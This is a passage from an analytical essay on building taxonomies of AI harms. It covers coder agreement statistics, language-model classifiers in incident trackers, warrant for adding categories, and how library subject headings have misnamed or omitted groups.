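How well a filter works depends on its labels, and two people often label the same thing differently. Librarians call the degree of agreement between them indexer consistency. A common measure divides the number of terms both indexers chose by the number of different terms either chose.

Suppose two people code the cloned-voice scam. The first chooses lost money, distress, lost privacy and fraud, and the second lost money, distress and damaged reputation. They share two of the five different terms they used, so their consistency is 2 ÷ 5 = 40%. Another common measure doubles the number of shared terms and divides by the total number of choices, which gives (2 × 2) ÷ (4 + 3) = 57%, so the same pair of records can look fairly poor or fairly good depending on the measure.

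Karen Markey reviewed studies of agreement between indexers in *Interindexer Consistency Tests* (1984) and found scores ranging from 4% to 82%. Some of that range comes from differences in the formulas, the materials and the number of terms that indexers could choose. No single figure represents how consistent indexers are, but the range is a reason not to assume that trained people will agree.

Both measures also ignore luck, which matters a great deal when there are few options. Suppose two coders each label 80 of 100 incidents "intentional" and 20 "unintentional", and their labels match for 80 incidents. Agreement of 80% sounds good. But if each had handed out the same labels at random, they would have matched on 68% of the incidents (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A statistic called kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders achieved:

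(0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.375 is only "fair".

These details make it hard to compare trees with facets. A question with three answers will produce more raw agreement than a list of 24 categories, even if coders understand both equally well. But a faceted record has more places for coders to disagree. If two people agree on each of six facets 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, only 53% of their complete records will match (0.9⁶). A tree whose users agree on a single category 70% of the time would look better if judged by matching records, although each of its records contains less information.

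### Annotators who wrote the categories

AIAAIC is a public repository of more than 1,500 incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. Volunteers developed its taxonomy, partly by testing how well they agreed with each other. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes a tree with nine types of harm and 69 specific harms. Annotators can assign any number of these to an incident, and they mark each as actual or potential.

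In nine rounds between February and April 2024, the working group made more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. For each incident, their software calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that works with any number of annotators. When annotators disagreed, the group discussed the case and adjusted the definitions, aiming for higher scores in later rounds.

This is a sensible way to find a badly worded category, but it is weak evidence that other people could use the taxonomy consistently. The annotators were testing categories their own group had written, and they kept changing them during the test. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet tested the taxonomy with anyone outside the group.

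The tree itself probably causes some disagreement between annotators. It has one category for the deterioration of a person's health and another for damage to public health. Its makers intend these as distinct harms but accept that both are likely to occur when many people fall ill. One annotator may tick both boxes and another only one. A faceted scheme could record ill health once and put the number of victims in a separate field, although annotators would still have to agree on how many people count as "the public".

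### Disagreements that come before classification

Before anyone classifies an incident, editors of the AI Incident Database often have trouble deciding what the incident is. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) groups the editors' difficulties under four headings.

Time is one of them. In the Dutch benefits scandal, it isn't clear when the faulty part of the system came into use, and the harm to families continued long after the accusations because many children went into foster care. Repetition is another. A translation tool can make the same offensive mistake for thousands of people, and the editors have proposed recording close copies as "variants" of one incident.

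Harm to society is hard to classify for a different reason. YouTube reportedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to say that any one viewer was harmed, but the effect on public debate could be serious. Finally, editors often can't find out basic facts, such as how a system worked or whether the damage would have happened without it.

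Facets can help with missing facts, because coders can mark one answer as uncertain without changing the rest. They do little for the other three problems. If one editor treats the Dutch scandal as a single incident and another creates a record for each family, their data will differ no matter how good the categories are.

A facet can also cause problems when it doesn't apply to every case. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy has a facet for the technical cause of a failure, but a convincing deepfake has no such cause, because the software did what its user wanted. Paeth and colleagues suggest that annotators could leave such cases out of that taxonomy. This would be reasonable, but it would remove many deliberate harms from any study that combined the taxonomy with another.

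The same paper reports that better definitions, examples and questions reduced the variation between annotators who used CSET's taxonomy. Some variation remained, partly because the annotators brought different cultural and personal experiences to the work.

### Two experts, eight models and ten incidents

Human annotators tire when labeling thousands of incidents, so several projects now use a language model instead. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses models to apply five taxonomies to the AI Incident Database. When the tracker began, Mylius estimated from spot checks that the models' severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents (*Scalable AI Incident Classification*, 2025).

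The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful test. Two people with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. The team compared eight models' classifications with those labels, using the agreement between the two people's original classifications as the baseline.

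The experts' agreement with each other was not a very high standard. It was only 0.31 for the severity of harm, which they rated in ten categories for each incident, and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act. Both figures are a form of kappa for ordered scales, in which large disagreements count more than small ones. The severity figure may understate their agreement, because most incidents cause only a few of the ten kinds of harm. The experts therefore probably gave many of the same low ratings, and agreement of that sort raises kappa very little.

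Several models matched or beat the experts' agreement on severity, cause, and the domains of the MIT risk taxonomy. They did badly on the AI Act, where four of the eight models agreed with the final labels less than chance would predict. The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With these added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the experts' agreement on all five taxonomies. It also gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time, compared with 69% for the least consistent model.

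This evidence is limited. For three of the taxonomies, a single incident moves the score by ten percentage points. The team also tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it used to develop them, so the scores may overstate how well the instructions work on new incidents. According to the update, future checks will use a separate set of incidents.

The standard itself also has a problem. Suppose the two experts agree on six incidents out of ten, and their discussion settles the other four, two in each expert's favour. Each expert then matches the final labels on eight incidents, although they matched each other on only six. A model that matches the final labels on six would equal the "human baseline" while doing worse than either expert. It would be fairer to compare the model with each expert's original answers, or with the final labels of experts who hadn't taken part in the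 discussion.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker's current *Harm Taxonomy* page lists 13 kinds of harm and states that the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. That may be enough to spot broad patterns, which the page says users should check with further analysis. But the classifier can't settle how severe a particular incident was, because the experts often disagreed about severity.

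### Trees and facets on the same incidents

No published study appears to have had people code the same AI incidents with both a tree and facets to see which gave more consistent records or made cases easier to find. The AI Incident Database has applied both CSET's taxonomy and the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy to some of its incidents, but the two cover different information, so a difference in agreement between coders might be unrelated to the taxonomies' structure.

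The MIT pilot comes closest to answering this, because its ten incidents were classified both by cause, using three small facets, and by subject, using a tree of seven domains and 24 subdomains. The models did best on cause, where all of them comfortably beat the experts' agreement. They were close to the experts on domains, and some fell slightly short on subdomains. These results could mean that facets are easier to apply, or only that short lists are easier than long ones. Someone guessing at random among three equally likely values would be right a third of the time, compared with about 4% for 24 subdomains.

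A better experiment would use a tree and a faceted scheme that draw the same distinctions. One group of coders would classify a few hundred incidents with the tree, and another would classify the same incidents with the facets. The researchers would measure agreement within each group, corrected for chance, then ask people who hadn't coded the incidents to find, say, every case in which a worker lost money. They would also need to record how long each group took, since a faceted scheme that was slightly more consistent but took three times as long might be a poor choice for a database that relies on volunteers.

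## What justifies adding a category of harm?

Coders can agree perfectly on how to apply a scheme that includes a category it shouldn't or has no category for a serious harm. The makers of a scheme therefore need a justification for each category, which librarians call its warrant. The usual definition comes from the classification researcher Clare Beghtol, who in 1986 described warrant as "the authority a classificationist invokes" to justify decisions about classes and later to verify them (quoted in Martínez-Ávila and Budd, 2017, *Epistemic warrant for categorizational activities and the development of controlled vocabularies*).

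### No books, no class

The best-known kind of warrant is what E. Wyndham Hulme, librarian of the British Patent Office, called literary warrant. Hjørland (2007), in *Literary warrant (and other kinds of warrant)*, quotes Hulme's rule that a heading needs proof that "a literature in book form" exists. In 1911, Hulme thought libraries shouldn't arrange their books on inorganic chemistry by element, as a chemist might, because hardly any element had books of its own. Nobody had yet published a monograph on the chemistry of iron or gold, for example, so a book classification didn't need a class for either.

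Hulme knew that iron mattered. *Literary Warrant* (Barité, 2018) mentions that he wrote a statistical history of the iron trade in England and Wales. But he was classifying books, and a class with no books in it doesn't help anyone find one, however important its subject.

Literary warrant is harder to defend as a rule for classifying events than for classifying documents. A library needs no class for a harm nobody has written about, but that harm may still be hurting people. The rule therefore suits the MIT AI Risk Repository, which classifies risks taken from documents, better than it suits a database of incidents.

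Hulme never specified how many books make a literature, and libraries have chosen very different numbers. According to Barité, Dewey's editors consider expanding the scheme when they find twenty or more works on a topic it doesn't provide for. The Library of Congress tells its cataloguers to create a subject heading the first time they encounter a distinct topic. Both rules are reasonable for their purpose, because a new shelf number can mean moving books, while a new heading takes little work.

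### Other kinds of warrant

Beghtol discussed three kinds of warrant besides literary warrant. Scientific or philosophical warrant comes from Henry Bliss, the librarian who created the original Bliss Classification and wanted classes to follow the consensus of scientists. Bliss also wanted classes to suit the way schools and universities teach, which Beghtol treated separately as educational warrant. Cultural warrant rests on the assumptions and concerns of a culture, which could be that of a country, a religion or an academic discipline.

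User warrant justifies adding a category because people keep asking for it. Lancaster argued in 1977 that user warrant could be more valuable than literary warrant. In 2002 Beghtol added an ethical warrant, because a system shared by many cultures should have room for each culture's concepts.

Suppose somebody proposes a category for the grief people feel when a company shuts down a chatbot they treated as a companion. Each kind of warrant would require different evidence for adding it.

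| Warrant | Evidence that would justify the category |
|---|---|
| Literary | Researchers or journalists have published work on this grief |
| Scientific or philosophical | Psychologists agree that it is a distinct condition |
| Educational | Courses for therapists teach it as a separate topic |
| Cultural | Members of some community regard it as a real loss, whatever outsiders think |
| User | People who use the database keep searching for it |
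| Ethical | A scheme used worldwide would treat that community unfairly by leaving it out |

The answers can easily conflict. Psychologists might conclude that this is ordinary grief, while thousands of people search the database for it. Barité (2019), in *Towards a General Conception of Warrants*, counts 21 kinds of warrant in the library literature and suggests that they multiplied partly because no single kind could settle every choice of term.

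### What 65 documents can justify

The MIT Repository rests on literary warrant. In the updated version of their 2024 paper, Slattery and colleagues drew 1,612 risks from 65 documents and fitted its categories to those risks. Some of the categories have very little literature behind them. They report that AI welfare and rights, which concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient, accounts for less than 1% of the risks and appears in two documents (3%). Risks from several AI systems interacting make up 3% of the risks and appear in three documents (5%).

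Neither category would meet Dewey's threshold of twenty works. Five more of the 24 subdomains would fall short, including competition between AI developers and dangerous capabilities. All 24 would pass the Library of Congress's test. The comparison with Dewey is a little harsh, though, because each of the 65 documents is a classification of AI risks and may summarize dozens of other works.

How well supported a category looks also depends on what people count. The three documents on interacting AI systems supplied about 48 risks, and the roughly 25 documents that cover environmental harm supplied about 64. The two subjects have similar support if we count risks, but environmental harm has about eight times as much if we count documents.

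The number of risks depends heavily on how finely writers divide them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the team added nine documents and about 600 categories of risk in April 2025, then another nine documents in December that contributed only about 200. This difference could have arisen without any change in the dangers of AI.

### Researchers and lawmakers notice different things

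For its *AI Governance Map*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative had a language model rate how well each bill or policy covers each subdomain. The table lists the best- and worst-covered subdomains with their shares of the Repository. It leaves out "governance failure", which scored highly, because the map warns that the model didn't understand that category well enough.

| Subdomain | Share of Repository risks | Share of Repository documents | Coverage in governance documents |
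|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise of privacy | 5% | 59% | Among the five highest |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 9% | 56% | Among the five highest |
| AI system vulnerabilities and attacks | 7% | 37% | Among the five highest |
| Lack of transparency | 3% | 33% | Among the five highest |
| Power centralization | 4% | 41% | Among the five lowest |
| Environmental harm | 4% | 38% | Among the five lowest |
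| Devaluation of human effort | 2% | 35% | Among the five lowest |
| Multi-agent risks | 3% | 5% | Among the five lowest |
| AI welfare and rights | <1% | 3% | Among the five lowest |

AI welfare and multi-agent risks get little attention in either the Repository's documents or the governance documents. Environmental harm appears in slightly more of the Repository's documents than lack of transparency does, but in the governance documents lack of transparency ranks near the top and environmental harm near the bottom. A taxonomy built from governance documents alone might therefore have several categories for transparency and none for the environment.

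Lawmakers may still consider environmental harm important. A data centre's water use, for example, may fall under ordinary environmental law, which a collection of AI documents would miss. The Initiative suggests that some risks, such as privacy, get more coverage because they fit established regulatory concepts. The collection consists mainly of proposed US government documents, most of them federal. When a document used governance language, the model also tended to mark risks as covered even if they weren't.

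### Categories from incidents and volunteers

The AIAAIC taxonomy began with things that had gone wrong. AIAAIC's old categories had become hard to manage as generative AI and emotion recognition brought new kinds of harm, so in June 2023 it put out an open call for volunteers. More than 25 people joined, met at least every two weeks, and decided by "rough consensus", without requiring everyone to agree.

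Abercrombie and colleagues describe how the group arrived at nine types of harm and 69 specific harms. The volunteers emailed about 50 users of the repository, including some of the group's own members, to ask what they needed. The volunteers also reviewed existing taxonomies and consulted human rights charters, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, to draft the definitions. Specialists in fields such as law, economics and sustainability commented on the draft, and the volunteers then revised it while testing it on real incidents. Members of the public also reviewed the taxonomy.

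The nine types cover harm to people's autonomy, bodies, minds, reputations, finances and rights, and harm to society and culture, to politics and the economy, and to the environment. Abercrombie and colleagues compare this list with eight other taxonomies, and only theirs includes all nine types. This is weak evidence that the list is complete, because the comparison used AIAAIC's own nine headings and so couldn't show whether another taxonomy had a tenth type.

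This process combined user warrant from the email survey, literary warrant from the earlier taxonomies, and something close to ethical warrant from the charters. The paper gives no rule for cases where these conflict, such as a harm that human rights lawyers consider serious but that appears in none of the incidents. The group presumably settled such cases by discussion. The 2024 paper presents the result as a first version and predicts that later additions will mostly be specific harms rather than new types.

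Incidents are less of an improvement on publications as a basis for categories than they may seem, because an incident enters a repository such as AIAAIC's only when somebody has written about it. AIAAIC's 1,500 or so incidents come from an estimated 10,000 news articles, research papers, legal documents and other reports. The writers are often journalists rather than researchers, and they have their own biases about what is interesting.

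### Categories made by law

A legislature can create a category of harm without showing that anyone has written about that harm or suffered it. The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into levels of risk and bans practices at the "unacceptable" level, such as some kinds of social scoring. Once the Act is in force, regulators need those categories whether or not researchers find them sensible.

None of Barité's 21 warrants is called legal warrant. The closest is probably organizational warrant, which Martínez-Ávila and Budd take from an American standard for controlled vocabularies. It justifies a term by the needs and priorities of the organization that will use it. For example, a regulator that has to enforce a ban needs a category for what is banned.

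Legal categories may still describe harm badly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has classified the AI Incident Database by the Act's levels and puts 5% of incidents at the unacceptable level and 26% at the high-risk level. A database built only from these two levels, the Act's strictest, would leave out the other 69%. Another set of figures from the same project gives 3% and 35%, which suggests that the boundary between the levels is hard to apply. The levels also depend largely on a system's purpose, so a hiring tool can be high-risk before it has harmed any applicant. This makes sense for a law meant to prevent harm but is less useful for recording it.

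### Three hard cases

Literary warrant can justify a category for a catastrophe that has never happened, because people may have written about the possibility. For example, an incident database has no case of terrorists using an AI model to design a virus that kills millions of people, and AIAAIC's volunteers deliberately limited their taxonomy to near-term risks and documented harms. But the Repository's subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appears in 57% of its documents, so literary warrant easily justifies the category.

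The 57% doesn't measure how likely the catastrophe is. The same number of writers might mention it whether the chance was one in ten or one in ten million, because the number of deaths would justify a warning either way. Publications can also come too late. Barité gives the example of anthrax. Its literature was fairly settled within biology and medicine until somebody mailed spores to people in the United States in 2001. Classifiers then had to connect anthrax with terrorism as well.

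A category for a common harm that people rarely report is much harder to justify. Suppose a program that screens tenants wrongly rejects 100,000 applicants a year, while voice-cloning scams hit 10,000 people. Most rejected applicants never learn why they were turned down, and only one in 10,000 finds out and tells a reporter, compared with one in 100 scam victims. The news would then contain 10 cases of wrongful rejection and 100 scams, although the rejections were ten times as common.

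User warrant wouldn't help much, because people don't search for a harm they don't know they have suffered. An experiment would provide better evidence. Researchers could submit pairs of rental applications that differ in one detail, such as the applicant's name, and see which ones the program rejects. The results could justify a category before any victim complained.

Without such tests, the lack of a category can perpetuate itself. Martínez-Ávila and Budd object that literary warrant is circular, because a topic without publications gets no class, which discourages people from studying it. Incident forms can have the same effect. The AI Incident Database uses a version of the Repository's taxonomy with 23 subdomains and no category for multi-agent risks, so its subdomain counts cannot show how many multi-agent incidents it holds.

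In the opposite case, people often discuss a harm but rarely record incidents of it. The Repository's socioeconomic and environmental domain appears in 76% of its documents, more than any other domain, and contains 19% of its risks. Yet the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* shows no more than three reported incidents in this domain in any year.

The low numbers could mean that writers exaggerate these harms, or that the harms don't happen as incidents. The translators who lost their work to AI lost it over three years, with no single event for a journalist to report, and a data centre uses electricity whether or not anything goes wrong. The Tracker also puts each incident in only one domain, so if an AI hiring system discriminates and also makes jobs worse, one of those harms isn't counted. The low numbers are therefore poor evidence that the harms are rare.

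### What the counts measure

Fraud shows the opposite mismatch. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 5% of the Repository's risks but about 27% of the incidents in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. This subdomain accounts for 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors, and those 426 are 35% of all incidents in the tracker.

The two figures are compatible because the Repository's share reflects researchers' attention, while the Tracker's reflects reporting. A researcher listing AI risks will probably include fraud once and has no reason to add it again for each new voice-cloning scam, but journalists keep covering such scams, at least while the story is new. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* warns that reporting is voluntary, so even the Tracker's figure comes from a biased sample.

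Neither incident counts nor lists of risks measure severity. A scam that costs $15,000 and a failure that kills 100 people each count as one incident, and each might take up one line in a list of risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative treats severity as a separate question and publishes an expert consensus on which risks would do the most harm. Experts can be wrong about this too, but severity is the right thing to ask them about.

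### Why count publications at all?

The best defence of literary warrant is that it restrains the classifier. Hulme called the classifier "merely the recorder" of divisions that writers had already made. Someone who thinks that AI systems can't suffer would probably never create a category for AI welfare, and someone convinced that they do suffer might create several. Under literary warrant, both would have to look at what people have published. They could agree to include the category without agreeing about whether any AI system has been harmed.

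The restraint is weaker than Hulme hoped, because somebody still has to choose the literature. The Repository's makers looked for documents that classify AI risks, so a new harm reported in a single paper might be left out until the writer of a broader list noticed it. Languages and countries with fewer publications also have less influence on the categories. Martínez-Ávila and Budd add that bias in selecting concepts is harder to detect when nobody states it.

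Hulme may also have been too suspicious of theory. Library classifications now use the periodic table, which Barité calls a scientific triumph. Even if classifiers rely on publications to decide which elements get a class, they can use chemistry to decide how those classes relate. Similarly, researchers' lists might justify categories for both fraud and lost money, but they won't show how to handle the overlap.

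### Combining warrants

Relying on one warrant keeps a scheme's evidence consistent but can make its categories look arbitrary. Barité describes an information science thesaurus with an entry for the Netherlands but none for Portugal or Romania, because its makers included only the countries discussed in their literature. An AI taxonomy could similarly have categories for biased hiring and biased lending but none for biased tenant screening. Its makers could complete the set on logical grounds, but they would need a limit, because a complete set can be larger than users need. Few libraries, for example, need a heading for each of the Moon's 1,517 named craters.

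A faceted scheme reduces the problem because its makers have to justify only the simple values, not every combination of them. If the lists include both "housing" and "unequal treatment", a coder can record biased tenant screening before anyone has published anything about it.

The most permissive rule for combining warrants is to accept a category if any one warrant supports it. This rule would admit the engineered virus because there are publications about it, the banned practices because they appear in law, and tenant screening as soon as an experiment found a problem. But the list would keep growing, and a small group could get a category added by publishing a few papers.

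Requiring at least two warrants would keep the list shorter. Fraud would pass easily, since about 25 of the Repository's documents and hundreds of incidents involve it. AI welfare would probably fail, since it appears in two documents and very little law. Any harm that researchers had only just discovered might also fail, which is a serious drawback when the technology changes this quickly.

A third approach is to use different warrants for different decisions. The American standard partly does this. It recommends choosing the more common name when writers use two names for one concept, and asking users to review drafts for missing or obsolete terms. Barité suggests taking hierarchical relationships from each discipline's formal classifications and choosing a warrant case by case for looser connections.

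This approach seems the most promising for AI harms, because the decisions are different. Publications, incidents or experiments could each justify including a category, while the law would determine which categories companies have to report. Experts could rate severity, and the people affected could help choose the names. Someone would still have to judge how much evidence is enough. Barité finds that librarians have no agreed method for combining warrants, although he cites research by Julia Bullard showing that people who design classifications combine them every day.

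The makers of a taxonomy could publish the evidence for each category beside it, whatever rule they choose for adding categories. The entry for AI welfare might read "two documents, no recorded incidents", and the entry for fraud "about 25 documents, 329 incidents". A regulator could then see that both categories have some evidence behind them, but only fraud has a long record of reported cases.

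## Whose harms are misnamed or left out?

A category can be well supported by evidence and still have an insulting name or sit in the wrong place. Librarians have argued about these faults mainly in subject headings for groups of people. The best-known critic is Sanford Berman, former head cataloguer of a county library in Minnesota. His book *Prejudices and Antipathies* (1971) criticized the Library of Congress's headings for people and proposed replacements.

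### Berman's 225 headings

In *Three Decades Since Prejudices and Antipathies*, Knowlton (2005) checked what the Library had done about each proposal by 2003. The table gives five examples.

| Heading in 1971 | Berman's remedy | Heading in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow peril | Cancel it and use headings such as "East and West" and "Racism" | None |
| Mohammedanism | Islam | Islam |
| Catholics as scientists | Catholic scientists | Catholic scientists |
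| Gipsies, with a reference from "Rogues and vagabonds" | Delete the reference | Romanies, with no such reference |
| Jewish criminals; Negro criminals | Drop such headings or add others beside them | Headings for several more groups, such as Italian American criminals, but none for white criminals |

Of the 225 headings Berman wanted changed, the Library had changed 88 (39%) almost exactly as he asked and another 54 (24%) partly. It had left 80 (36%) as they were. Berman guessed that the Library had adopted no more than half of his suggestions. He was right if only the close matches count, but the share is 63% if partial changes count too.

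These figures measure agreement with Berman, and some of his proposals were debatable. For example, he wanted a reference linking "Poor" and "Capitalism", which the Library didn't add. The figures also can't show that he caused the changes. Knowlton describes the book as part of a wider trend, and a computerized catalogue introduced in 1986 made headings much easier to change.

The bias came partly from a reasonable rule. In 1951 David Haykin, who ran subject cataloguing at the Library of Congress, wrote that a heading should be the one the reader will look for. This is a form of user warrant, but cataloguers had to guess who the reader was. The librarian Joan Marshall concluded in 1977 that they had imagined a white, Christian, heterosexual man from America or Western Europe.

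Some of Berman's critics replied that biased headings merely reflected biased books, which is close to an appeal to literary warrant. They were partly right, since a historian may well search for "yellow peril" because the phrase appears in old titles. A cross-reference would help that historian without making the phrase the Library's own label, but *Contra Berman* (Durusau, 2010) quotes Berman's demand that the phrase not reappear as a reference to other headings.

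### The harm that categories do

Berman was mostly concerned with words, but headings can do harm in other ways. Adler and Tennis (2013), in *Toward a Taxonomy of Harm*, tried to classify the harm that classification does. They started from a 2001 study by Hope Olson and Rose Schlegl, who reviewed librarians' complaints about catalogues and found five recurring faults. Cataloguers treated some topics as exceptions, isolated them from the mainstream, left them out, placed them badly or gave them biased names. Adler and Tennis added erasure (removing something that used to be there) and pathologization (treating people as medical cases).

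The result is a small faceted scheme that combines nine kinds of participant, such as governments and industry, with these seven practices and four kinds of victim, which allows 252 descriptions. The practices overlap, however. The paper includes a bracketed question about whether "exception" is a broader category that includes three of the others.

Four faults cover most cases and are fairly easy to tell apart: an offensive name, a group marked as the exception to an unstated norm, a topic placed under a damaging parent category, and a topic that is scattered across categories or missing. Separating them is useful because renaming fixes only the first.

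Olson and Schlegl suggested that the problem came partly from librarians' focus on users, pursuit of objectivity and reliance on standards, and not just from careless cataloguing. Haykin's rule is a good example of the focus on users, since he was trying to serve readers.

### "Illegal aliens"

In 2014, students at Dartmouth College came across the heading "Illegal aliens" while doing research and began a campaign to change it, according to Roll Call's *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term 'Illegal Aliens'* (2016). The Library of Congress refused at first, replying that no other term was legally accurate, according to a paraphrase on the Connecticut College site ResearchScapes.

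In March 2016 the Library changed its mind and announced that the phrase had "become pejorative". It planned to use "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration" instead and to revise about 6,900 records. These two changes were among nearly 100 routine updates. Within weeks, C&RL News' *Washington Hotline* reports, Diane Black, a Republican congresswoman from Tennessee, introduced a bill to forbid the two changes. The Library then ran a survey and promised a decision by the end of the year. In its *Resolution on Replacing the Library of Congress Subject Heading "Illegal Aliens"* (2021), the American Library Association complained that librarians were still waiting more than four and a half years after the survey closed.

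Some libraries stopped using "illegal alien" before the Library of Congress did. Harvard's removed the phrase from its catalogue in January 2021, according to Harvard University's *Harvard Library ends use of subject heading 'illegal alien'*. That November, the Library of Congress replaced the heading with "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration". ALA (2021) welcomed the end of a "dehumanizing" term. Republican senators Ted Cruz and Mike Braun called the change "politically motivated" in a letter that the left-wing site Daily Kos quoted to mock it.

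The final version restored the word "illegal", which the 2016 plan had dropped, but applied it to an act instead of a person. That looks like a compromise between the law's vocabulary and respect for the people described. The final version also replaced one compound heading with two simpler ones that cataloguers combine, much as in a faceted scheme. The usual drawback is ambiguity, since a book about legal immigrants' opinions of illegal immigration could get the same two headings as a book about people who immigrated illegally.

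Most categories in AI harm taxonomies name harms, not groups of people, so they are less likely to insult anyone, but a name can still imply blame. Slattery and colleagues begin their definition of "Overreliance and unsafe use", a subdomain of the MIT AI Risk Repository, with users "anthropomorphizing, trusting, or relying on" AI systems. If a company advertises a chatbot as a doctor and a patient is injured by following its bad advice, the injury will probably go under a name that makes the patient sound careless. "Harm through trust in AI" would cover the same cases without implying who was at fault.

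### A gulf and a lake

The Library can act much faster when a president wants a name changed. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to rename the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America" and to change Denali, the Alaskan mountain, back to Mount McKinley. On the morning of 18 February, when the name "Gulf of America" was less than a month old, the Library told cataloguers about 45 resulting changes to its headings. Fox (2026), in *Library of Congress*, points out that comments were due the same day, although cataloguers normally get three weeks. The changes took effect in March. In a letter reproduced on the blog Stephen's Lighthouse, a committee of the American Library Association objected that the changes were based on politics and not on literary warrant.

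The Library changed its heading for Lake Ontario even faster. Trump renamed the lake "Lake America" in an order dated 27 August 2026. The Library scheduled the new heading on 3 September, allowed no comments, and approved it on 11 September. By contrast, the Library's *Tentative Monthly List 05 LCSH (May 2025)*, which contains proposals from outside the Library, stayed open for comments until March 2026. Berman, now 92, typed a letter to the Library that began "DON'T DO IT".

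The Library cited a 1947 law on standardizing geographic names within the federal government. Fox finds this unconvincing because, under the Library's manual, cataloguers should prefer names from the US Board on Geographic Names but also consult other authorities, and the Library already departs from the Board by using "Great Britain" instead of "United Kingdom".

Readers who look up Lake Ontario should still find the books, since the Library of Congress' *Tentative Monthly List 09 LCSH 2 (September 2026)* keeps the old name as a cross-reference, along with older ones such as Kaniatarí:io Lake. But the new name also appears in a related heading, as the same list places the Golden Horseshoe, a region of Canada, under "America, Lake, Region".

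Cruz and Braun complained in 2021 that a change was political, and librarians made the same complaint in 2025, so the complaint alone doesn't separate a good change from a bad one. The blog Everybody's Libraries, whose author runs an online catalogue, proposes three better tests: whether readers will find things under the name, whether it respects the people concerned, and whether other libraries use it. "Lake America" fails the first two, because few people use the name and Trump announced it to retaliate against Canada in a trade war. "Noncitizens" is respectful but makes things harder to find, at least for readers who still type the old phrase.

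The speed of these changes matters for AI harms because governments may come to run official taxonomies. A government that disliked hearing about discrimination by AI systems could rename or drop that category in about a week.

### The exception to an unstated norm

Adler and Tennis point out that there is a heading for "Women accountants" but none for "Male accountants", because cataloguers take maleness for granted. Foskett's scheme for occupational safety did the same with its special classes of workers. Knowlton found that treating Christianity as the default was still common in 2003, when a plain heading for a religious topic usually meant a Christian one and other religions needed a label.

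A heading that marks a group is sometimes useful, for example to someone who studies women in accountancy. But the lack of a matching heading for men makes men the standard from which women differ.

The MIT Repository has a similar pair of categories. A speech recognition system that fails for nearly everyone fits "Lack of capability or robustness", while one that works for English speakers but fails for Swahili speakers fits "Unequal performance across groups". The second category is justified because the inequality is a harm in addition to the errors. But the two categories belong to different domains, so an engineer who reads only the domain on system failures may conclude that the second system works well.

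Recording the victims' language, sex and other characteristics in every incident would treat all groups alike. But coders would have trouble filling in these fields, because a news report is more likely to mention that a victim spoke Swahili than that a victim spoke English. Blank fields would then stand for the majority, leaving the norm unstated again.

### The wrong parent

In 2007 the Library of Congress replaced the heading "Sexual deviation" with "Paraphilias", a psychiatric term that cataloguers considered more neutral. Adler and Tennis argue that the new heading did a different kind of damage. The publisher of *Part-Time Perverts* (2011), a feminist book, describes it as moving the discussion of perversion away from psychiatry. The book's only headings were "Paraphilias" and "Sex customs". "Paraphilias" puts the book back into psychiatry, and most readers wouldn't think to search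 for that term.

Their other example is more debatable. Dewey's scheme treated eugenics as a biological science in 1911, but by the 1950s classifiers could no longer place a book on eugenics there. Adler and Tennis see this as a kind of erasure, because it hides the connection between eugenics and population genetics. One could reply that keeping eugenics among the sciences would also do harm, by lending it an authority it doesn't deserve.

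A worse case is the MIT Repository's subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. It covers people who use AI to gain "a personal advantage over others", and its definition includes "creating humiliating or sexual imagery" as an example. If some boys use an AI tool to make a fake nude picture of a 15-year-old classmate and pass it around, what they did to her falls in the same category as voice-cloning scams and plagiarized essays.

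It could also go under "Exposure to toxic content," which includes child sexual abuse material, but that subdomain is about AI systems that expose their users to such material. Neither category is defined by the harm to the girl, since the earlier one is based on what the boys gained and this one on what viewers saw. None of the 24 subdomain names mentions sexual abuse.

This affects the statistics too. The MIT AI Incident Tracker puts 329 incidents in the fraud subdomain, although some of them may be sexual abuse. A minister who saw that number might give more money to the police unit for financial crime.

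A topic can be misplaced without insulting anyone. The Repository puts AI welfare in its domain for AI safety, failures and limitations, but if AI systems can suffer, mistreating them is not a failure of the systems. The Repository probably puts the topic there only because no other domain fits better.

### Scattered or absent

Every hierarchical classification scatters some subjects, so some readers have to search in more places than others. Howard and Knowlton (2018), in *Browsing through Bias*, found that readers browsing for African American or LGBTQIA studies in libraries that use the Library of Congress Classification have to look in many places, because these fields cut across disciplines. Someone studying how AI harms disabled people would have the same difficulty with the MIT Repository. Unfair hiring, poor speech recognition and leaked medical records are in three different subdomains,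 none of which has "disability" in its name.

A topic can also be missing because of where the makers looked. The Repository's search covered only documents in English, since the team lacked the resources to find and translate others. The team also excluded documents about a single place or industry because it wanted broad classifications. This second rule would exclude a list of the harms of AI lending in Kenya, even if the list were in English.

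Slattery and colleagues recorded the country of each document's corresponding author. Of the 65 documents, 18 came from the United States, 11 from the United Kingdom, 9 from China and 8 from Germany, so these four countries account for 46, or 71%. They also name India, Iran and Brazil, among others, but no country in Africa.

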